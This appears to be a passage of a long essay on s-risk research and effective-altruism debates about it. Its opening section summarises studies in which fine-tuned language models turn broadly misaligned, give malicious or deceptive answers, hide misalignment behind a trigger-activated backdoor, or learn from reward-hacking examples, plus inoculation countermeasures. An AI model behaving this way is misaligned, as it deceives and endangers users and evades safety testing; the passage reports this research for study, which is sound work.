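The persona agenda has produced more evidence, though about today's language models rather than the systems CLR fears. A persona is a set of character traits that tend to appear together in a model's training text. If training rewards one trait, the model may start to display the others.

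Betley, Warncke and colleagues demonstrated this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They trained models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the models sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or behaved deceptively. In the worst case, 50% of the answers were misaligned.

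In an earlier paper on the experiment, the team had looked for the cause. When they changed the training examples so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misalignment did not appear. So the flawed code alone was not enough, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. They also trained models to write insecure code only after a particular trigger. These models were misaligned when the trigger was present and seemed normal without it, so an ordinary safety test could miss the problem.

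Less obviously harmful training can have similar effects. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at small tasks such as writing poems. One of the models, GPT-4.1, then produced fantasies about dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. Woodruff found in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training the same model to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture made an average of 15.9% of its answers misaligned.

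CLR researchers led work on a countermeasure, inoculation prompting, in which trainers add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction before anyone uses the model. Because the instruction already explains the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. In a simple test, the training answers were all in Spanish and capital letters. When trained with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. Anthropic has since found that the method can prevent the broader misalignment that results from cheating in training.

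The latest studies have found drawbacks to inoculation. Riché and Warncke showed in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) that a model may associate everything it learns with the training instruction, including the traits the trainers want. Varying the instruction's wording brought back the wanted traits, but also some of the unwanted ones. Inoculation can also leave a "backdoor", so that a similar instruction later brings out the unwanted trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), Dymkiewicz and colleagues greatly reduced this by training on clearly safe examples without the instruction. It was enough for 5% of the examples to be safe if the trainers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training.

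Another method puts the unwanted trait into a temporary add-on, which the trainers discard afterwards. In tests on five families of models, it gave better trade-offs between keeping good traits and suppressing bad ones, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Versions that kept more good traits generally suppressed the bad ones less.

Warncke, Riché and Tan argued in *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025) that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risks and s-risks. The experiments support part of this by showing that malicious behaviour can appear without anyone intending it, and that fairly small changes in training can make it less common. But a model that recommends poison may be playing a villain, and none of these experiments tested whether it would keep trying to cause suffering if it had real power. The 50% figure is therefore weak evidence about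 the probability of an s-risk.

One CLR project that comes closer to the question examines whether models become spiteful after training on zero-sum games, but the results were still unpublished when CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) came out. In the summer of 2026, CLR decided to narrow its persona research to malevolent personas. That should bring the experiments closer to s-risks, since much of the earlier work studied how to control which traits a model learns in general.

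### Baumann's broader approach

Gloor's influence on Baumann is easier to document than his influence on CLR's latest agendas. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) uses the definition from Althaus and Gloor's essay, and his introduction to s-risks cites and recommends the essay. In 2017, he and Gloor also published a discussion about the meaning of intelligence and tool use.

Baumann began with a similar view of AI. He used the term "worst-case AI safety" for developing safety measures specifically against s-risks instead of aiming for the best possible future, and he thought surrogate goals were a promising example. But he doubted that anyone could foresee most of the ways things might go wrong, just as medieval knights could not have conceived of the atomic bomb.

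In *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), Baumann therefore looked for conditions that would make many different disasters more likely or more severe. Bad government, for instance, can prevent an effective response to a disaster even if it didn't cause it. Suppose there are ten separate routes to an s-risk, and bitter political division has doubled the probability of each from 0.25% to 0.5%. Ending the division would lower the total risk by about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about half a point for closing off one route completely, and it would not require knowing which route would have led to an s-risk.

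Malevolent leaders are another risk factor. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann noted that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had been involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. Keeping such people out of power would help against many dangers, whatever technology they might use. Warncke's case for studying malicious AI personas similarly starts from the suffering that powerful humans with these traits can cause.

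Baumann set out his case in the book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) and continues this work at the Center for Reducing Suffering, which he co-founded. He recommends a wide range of social and political measures, including concern for animals and digital minds, international cooperation to prevent AI arms races, and less polarised politics. These measures also address incidental s-risks, since an AI without malicious traits could still serve a society that treated digital minds as ours treats farmed animals.

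Baumann also relies less than Gloor on the scale of the far future. He thinks s-risks are much larger than present-day suffering, but not necessarily by many orders of magnitude. Like Gloor, he wants to cooperate with people who have other values. He opposes any attempt by one group to stop technological progress on its own, though he thinks slower progress could be part of a political compromise.

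The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and Tobias Baumann agree that nobody can predict how an s-risk would come about. CLR responds by studying traits that could make AI systems dangerous in many scenarios, while Baumann also wants to change the society that builds and governs them. CLR's approach allows controlled experiments, which are hard to run on a political culture. Baumann's depends less on whether today's language models resemble future AI systems.

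Baumann and CLR remain closely connected. He was already a trustee in December 2021, and CLR's 2026 *Team* page still lists him as one of its six trustees.

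## Objections within effective altruism and the replies

Most critics of s-risk research within effective altruism accept that astronomical suffering would be terrible, but they dispute whether preventing it should take priority over securing a long and happy future. Some people who spent years working on s-risks also doubt that anyone knows how to prevent them.

### Happy lives and miserable ones

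Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, made an influential case against one family of suffering-focused views in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). Negative utilitarians judge actions by their consequences and give suffering priority over happiness. Ord distinguished four versions:

- On the absolute version, only suffering counts.
- On the lexical version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight.
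- On the lexical threshold version, happiness can outweigh some suffering, but beyond a certain amount of suffering it no longer can.
- On the weak version, suffering simply counts for more, for instance at a fixed exchange rate.

He objected that such views can recommend what is worse for everyone. Even if everyone alive would gladly accept a pinprick in exchange for decades of joy, the trade would be bad under the first two versions, because no amount of joy makes up for the pinprick. The absolute version also seems to favour destroying the world painlessly. The weak version avoids these conclusions, but its exchange rate is hard to interpret because happiness and suffering have no common unit, a difficulty Gloor also acknowledged.

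Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who defends suffering-focused ethics, replied in *The World Destruction Argument* that traditional utilitarians have a similar problem. If someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with happier beings, total happiness would rise, so a traditional utilitarian should apparently approve. The problem would then come from maximising a total, whether or not that total gives suffering extra weight. Gloor avoids the conclusion because he thinks we have duties to people who want to go on living.

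Some people argue that if a being prefers existing to not existing, its life cannot be bad on balance. Gloor replied that evolution was unlikely to produce creatures that readily judged their own lives not worth living. Someone could also engineer beings that always preferred consciousness to unconsciousness but felt only agony. Gloor accepted that their preference would be a strong reason not to kill them, but he found it unacceptable to think that creating them was fine. The example shows that a wish to live does not prove that a life contains more good than bad, but it leaves open whether ordinary people's joys can outweigh their pains.

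In *Against neutrality about creating happy lives* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued against a more moderate position, held by many people, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. He argues that a wonderful life is enormously valuable to the person who lives it.

Neutrality also has a logical problem. Suppose we could create Ann with a good life, create her with an even better life, or not create her. If creating her with either life is exactly as good as not creating her, the two lives must be equally good, but the second is obviously better. Gloor conceded that philosophers have found it very difficult to build an acceptable theory around neutrality. The view that it is bad to create even slightly imperfect lives avoids this problem, but most people find it too pessimistic.

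Gloor responds by giving up the search for a theory that ranks every possible population. He would instead ask what existing people want the future to be like and what rules should govern the creation of new beings. For example, a rule might require anyone who creates Ann to give her the better life, without settling whether they should create her at all. He expects careful reflection to lead people to several consistent views rather than a single correct one. But people deciding whether to colonise space may still want to know how much happiness would justify how much suffering, and his approach gives them no common answer.

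Carlsmith's argument does not answer that question either, because someone can agree that happy lives are good to create and still deny that any number of them makes up for a life of torture. The debate continued in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), which criticizes "Is It Good to Make Happy People?" by William MacAskill, another founder of effective altruism.

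### Whether the future will be good enough

People who share values may still disagree about what will happen. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued that humanity's survival is probably good even for people who give considerable weight to suffering. They expected future people's concern for others to outweigh any desire to harm them. Like Gloor, they counted the benefit of avoiding lesser catastrophes that humanity would survive. Brauner had commented on a draft of Gloor's essay earlier that year.

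In a 2021 critique, DiGiovanni questioned both their moral assumptions and their optimism. Most people's kindness is only limited reassurance if a few cruel leaders could do enormous harm, or if a well-meaning society uses software without realising that the software suffers.

Gloor himself gave one of the better reasons for optimism, which is that a future civilisation would aim for extremely good outcomes, whereas extremely bad ones require things to go wrong in very specific ways. He thought this applied only at the extremes. It seemed reasonable to him to treat moderately good and moderately bad futures as about equally likely.

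He also doubted that these probabilities were often the real source of disagreement. Someone who is strongly suffering-focused would work on s-risks even if they were very unlikely, while someone who values happiness and suffering equally would need a much higher probability before changing priorities.

Still, Gloor listed developments that might make him more hopeful, perhaps enough to give some kind of utopia a 10% chance if humanity colonises space. They included a country ending poverty through redistribution without serious side effects, a major international agreement on climate change or AI, and many countries banning factory farming, especially for reasons other than cost. He also listed a strict law against AI methods that might needlessly create sentient minds, and breakthroughs that made most AI safety researchers more optimistic. He was not persuaded by the economic argument that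 self-interest will lead people to organise the future sensibly, because he thought humans had a poor record of such foresight.

Other researchers have challenged the assumption that survival is good on balance without adopting Gloor's values. An essay from the Sentience Institute, which studies the expansion of moral concern, argues that prioritising extinction risk reduction requires the expected value of human survival and space colonisation to be highly positive. If it is only slightly positive, improving the quality of the future may be a better use of resources. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* adds that human extinction may be the lesser evil, given how bad the future could be. But the same essay suggests that humans plausibly improve animal welfare by reducing the number of wild animals, whose lives may be bad on average. Whether human survival is good on balance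 can therefore depend on how one counts wild animals, which most discussions of extinction leave out.

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) examines what follows if we do not know whether the long-term future is good on balance. Under a strong form of this ignorance, preventing extinction becomes less cost-effective than some global health charities.

MacAskill has moved partway towards the s-risk researchers' position. His series *Better Futures* (2025) compares the value lost through extinction with the value lost when humanity survives but falls far short of its potential. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation achieves on average 10% of the value it could. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points of the possible value. Making every surviving civilisation as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90 = 72 points, or 36 times as much.

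This supports working on the quality of the future, as Gloor recommended in 2018 even to people with upside-focused views. But most of the 72-point shortfall could be missing happiness. Someone with a downside-focused view would want to know how much of it is suffering, and the calculation does not separate the two.

### Leaving the decision to wiser descendants

Another reply to Gloor is that nobody needs to settle these questions now. If humanity survives, our descendants will know more and can decide whether to colonise space. If they conclude that preventing suffering comes first, they can stay on Earth or expand very carefully. Extinction would take that choice away for ever. Some effective altruists have therefore argued that even a 1–20% credence in upside-focused views is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority.

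Gloor thought this argument from "option value" was much weaker than it looked, because option value helps in the futures that least need it. If thoughtful altruists who are willing to change their minds control the future, they will already have avoided most bad outcomes. He worries about futures in which events pass a point of no return before such people get to decide.

Suppose humanity survives in 100 possible futures. Careful altruists are in charge in 60 of them and cause no s-risks, while four of the other 40 contain an s-risk. Leaving the decision to our descendants does nothing about those four, because the argument for doing so relies on a careful decision that nobody in them makes. Gloor did not think a long period of wise reflection was even the most likely outcome.

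Gloor accepted some of the option value argument, however. Our descendants might still find some s-risks left to reduce after they had reflected. They might also learn something that changes the whole question, perhaps about infinite quantities of value, or find that failing to prevent suffering elsewhere in the universe is a bigger danger than causing it. If reflection leads many people to upside-focused views, the future may also be more valuable by those views than it seems now. Gloor thought option value was highly relevant for someone who finds upside-focused views fairly plausible.

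The disagreement also depends on how one should act under moral uncertainty. One method is to favour whichever view has the most at stake. In a universe with room for vast numbers of happy beings, this gives upside-focused views nearly all the influence, even if one thinks they are probably wrong. Gloor gave this method some weight but preferred the moral parliament, in which a view with a tenth of the seats cannot overrule the rest on its own.

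### Whether anyone can tell what helps

The most damaging objection for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) came from its own director, Jesse Clifton, who had believed for six years that reducing s-risks was the most important work in the world. He stepped down in January 2025 and explained in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025) that he had become increasingly convinced that we are "clueless" about whether such work reduces or increases expected suffering. CLR's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but the board and the remaining staff had not.

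Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) set out a general version of the problem in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. They think that when evidence is very poor, any single probability is arbitrary, and a reasonable person should consider a range of probabilities instead. One option is then better than another only if it is at least as good under every probability in the range and better under some.

Their main example, taken from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, is a donor choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation. In a version with slightly different numbers, the malaria donation does 10 units of good by saving a child, and the other does 1 unit by granting a sick child's wish. Saving lives also affects population growth, which could eventually exhaust natural resources. Exhausting them would do future people 100 units of harm, and avoiding this would do them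 50 units of good.

If the donor grants the wish, the chance of exhaustion is 30%, and the expected total is 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If the donor saves the child, the chance could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. At 10%, the expected total is 10 + 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 50 = 45, and at 80% it is 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60, so the donor cannot say which donation is better overall.

Most people would still save the child. "Bracketing" is a rule meant to justify this by setting aside the people for whom the donor is clueless about what would be best. In the version Kollin and colleagues prefer, the donor looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries about whom there is a clear answer. Here that group is the two children, and 10 is more than 1. Since we are usually more clueless about the far future than the near one, the rule favours near-term work.

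Defenders of work on the far future reply that some events, such as extinction or the creation of a benevolent superintelligence, would fix the course of history and so make the distant future easier to predict. Kollin and colleagues answer that we can know which of these events would be good without knowing how to bring them about. Reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and provoke a first strike, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a bioweapon. Even warning people about a catastrophe might give someone the idea of causing it. S-risk researchers have reason to take this danger seriously, since threats of extreme suffering are among the things they want to prevent.

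Hilary Greaves and MacAskill had argued that no reasonable range of probabilities would be wide enough to defeat the case for prioritizing the far future. For example, they did not think it reasonable to consider that work on AI risk might save only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. Kollin and colleagues found this overconfident, particularly because we have no principled way to assign probabilities to possibilities nobody has thought of yet.

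Bracketing can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, which might lead someone to pay for a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Kollin and colleagues have a rule for sequences of choices that prevents this, but they are not confident that it is the best one. A commenter on *Bracketing Cluelessness* worried that people who avoid every problem they are clueless about may never learn enough to stop being clueless, and may lose influence to those who are willing to guess.

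One can also accept that we are clueless without accepting bracketing. Helping people now still has unknown later effects, and bracketing leaves them out without showing that they cancel out. Clifton moved to animal welfare grantmaking at the funder Polaris Ventures. He thought this work was more likely to be justified by his values, but he was not sure that it avoided the problem either.

Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that the low probability of the worst outcomes makes it harder to find reliable ways of preventing them, but they decided to continue. In its 2025 plans, the Center on Long-Term Risk introduced an agenda called "strategic readiness" to study when and how an intervention robustly reduces s-risks. By December, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) planned to examine how its work on AI personas and safe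 Pareto improvements might backfire, and under what conditions anyone could safely put it into practice. These plans seriously address the objection, but they depend on more research being able to narrow the uncertainty, which is one of the things Clifton came to doubt.

Magnus Vinding, a writer on suffering-focused ethics, was not convinced that we are completely clueless, but asked what would follow if we were. Suppose someone has 95% credence in the view that all consequences count and 5% in the view that only reasonably foreseeable ones do. If the first view gives no guidance, they can follow the second, however little weight it has. In one illustration, Vinding discounts the future at a rate under which the next 700 years contain 99% of the value we can influence.

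A reader replied that different limits may lead to opposite conclusions. A donation towards more humane slaughter prevents pain soon, but over a longer period it might raise the price of meat from large animals in a way that increases wild animal suffering. Whether the donation is good depends on where one sets the limit, and the reader saw no reason to prefer one limit to another. Vinding answered that his approach does not require discount rates, but the reader thought that any other limit would need a justification too.

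In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding replied with an argument that appeals to virtue as well as consequences. He imagined a general whose soldiers are torturing people and who could stop them at once. A compassionate person would give the order without first working out its effects over millions of years. This is a good reason not to let cluelessness excuse indifference, but it helps less in choosing between two AI research projects, because compassion is no guide to which is more likely to backfire.

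Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, recommended working towards more concrete goals shared by people with many different values, such as greater cooperation and safeguards against malevolent leaders. Progress on these goals is easier to measure than the probability of an s-risk, and they give people practical work to do. They also address conditions that could make several kinds of disaster worse, which is close to Baumann's approach. Broad agreement makes a goal easier to pursue, but its long-term effects may still be impossible to predict. Ajantaival accepted that cluelessness might remain a problem and warned against acting too early, since increasing s-risks could be the worst thing a person ever does.

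The debate now extends beyond s-risks. The announcement of a Cluelessness Critiques Competition (2026) offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique. Its author had earlier written that people could improve the future by preventing catastrophes or by improving the futures in which we survive. DiGiovanni's work on possibilities we are unaware of had raised the question of whether anyone can justify either approach.

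### Cooperation and its limits

One commenter on Gloor's 2018 essay thought "downside-focused" covered too many views to support any conclusions. The commenter went through Ord's four versions of negative utilitarianism and added a fifth case, a traditional utilitarian who works on suffering for purely practical reasons. This utilitarian would agree with a weak negative utilitarian about almost everything, yet Gloor's terms might group the weak negative utilitarian with someone who believes only suffering counts.

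Gloor replied that he was classifying priorities. He expected views about the long-term future to fall roughly into two clusters. One recommends work to prevent extinction and secure humanity's potential, and the other recommends cooperative work on s-risks. But he later called the distinction crude and said some plausible views might not fit on the spectrum. The distinction is therefore most useful for people who already know roughly what they value and want to know what to work on.

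The commenter also suggested that a strict negative utilitarian should perhaps try to blow up the world. Gloor replied with his argument against sabotage. He and others who share his case for cooperation are committed to that argument, but other people with a downside-focused view may not follow it.

Ord has claimed that people who judge actions by more than their consequences should be especially concerned about preventing extinction. Gloor agreed that very few of them would welcome extinction, but thought it more natural for them to prioritize preventing harm. Many such people think it worse to violate someone's rights than to fail to create something good, so they may care more about avoiding future atrocities than about reaching a utopia.

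Knutsson objected from the other direction in *Problems in Effective Altruism and Existential Risk and What to Do About Them* (2019), which accused leading people and organisations in the movement of using their influence to discourage suffering-focused and pessimistic ideas. He also criticised communication guidelines that the Effective Altruism Foundation, CLR's parent organisation at the time, had asked others to follow. The foundation presented the guidelines as a way for people with different values to cooperate. Both sides could agree that writers should treat other people's views fairly and still disagree about when tact is a reason to leave something unsaid. This is a difficulty for moral cooperation, because a small group that depends on the goodwill of a larger one may give up more than it would in a fair bargain.

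CLR researchers have also come to doubt the most ambitious argument for cooperation, which extends it to distant agents we can never contact. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, which CLR lists under 2024, DiGiovanni suggested that our decisions may be much more closely correlated with those of agents who share our values than with those of agents who do not. A reader had raised a similar objection with Gloor in 2017.

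The strength of the correlation matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a player who helps loses 1 unit and the other player gains 3, so helping is worthwhile only if it raises the probability that the other player helps by more than one third. If agents with different values reason too differently from us, our choice to help them is too little evidence that they will help us. DiGiovanni thought this was a problem at least for humans and early AI systems, and probably for advanced superintelligences as well. People on Earth can still make agreements and see whether others keep them, so the ordinary reasons for moral cooperation do not depend on this argument.
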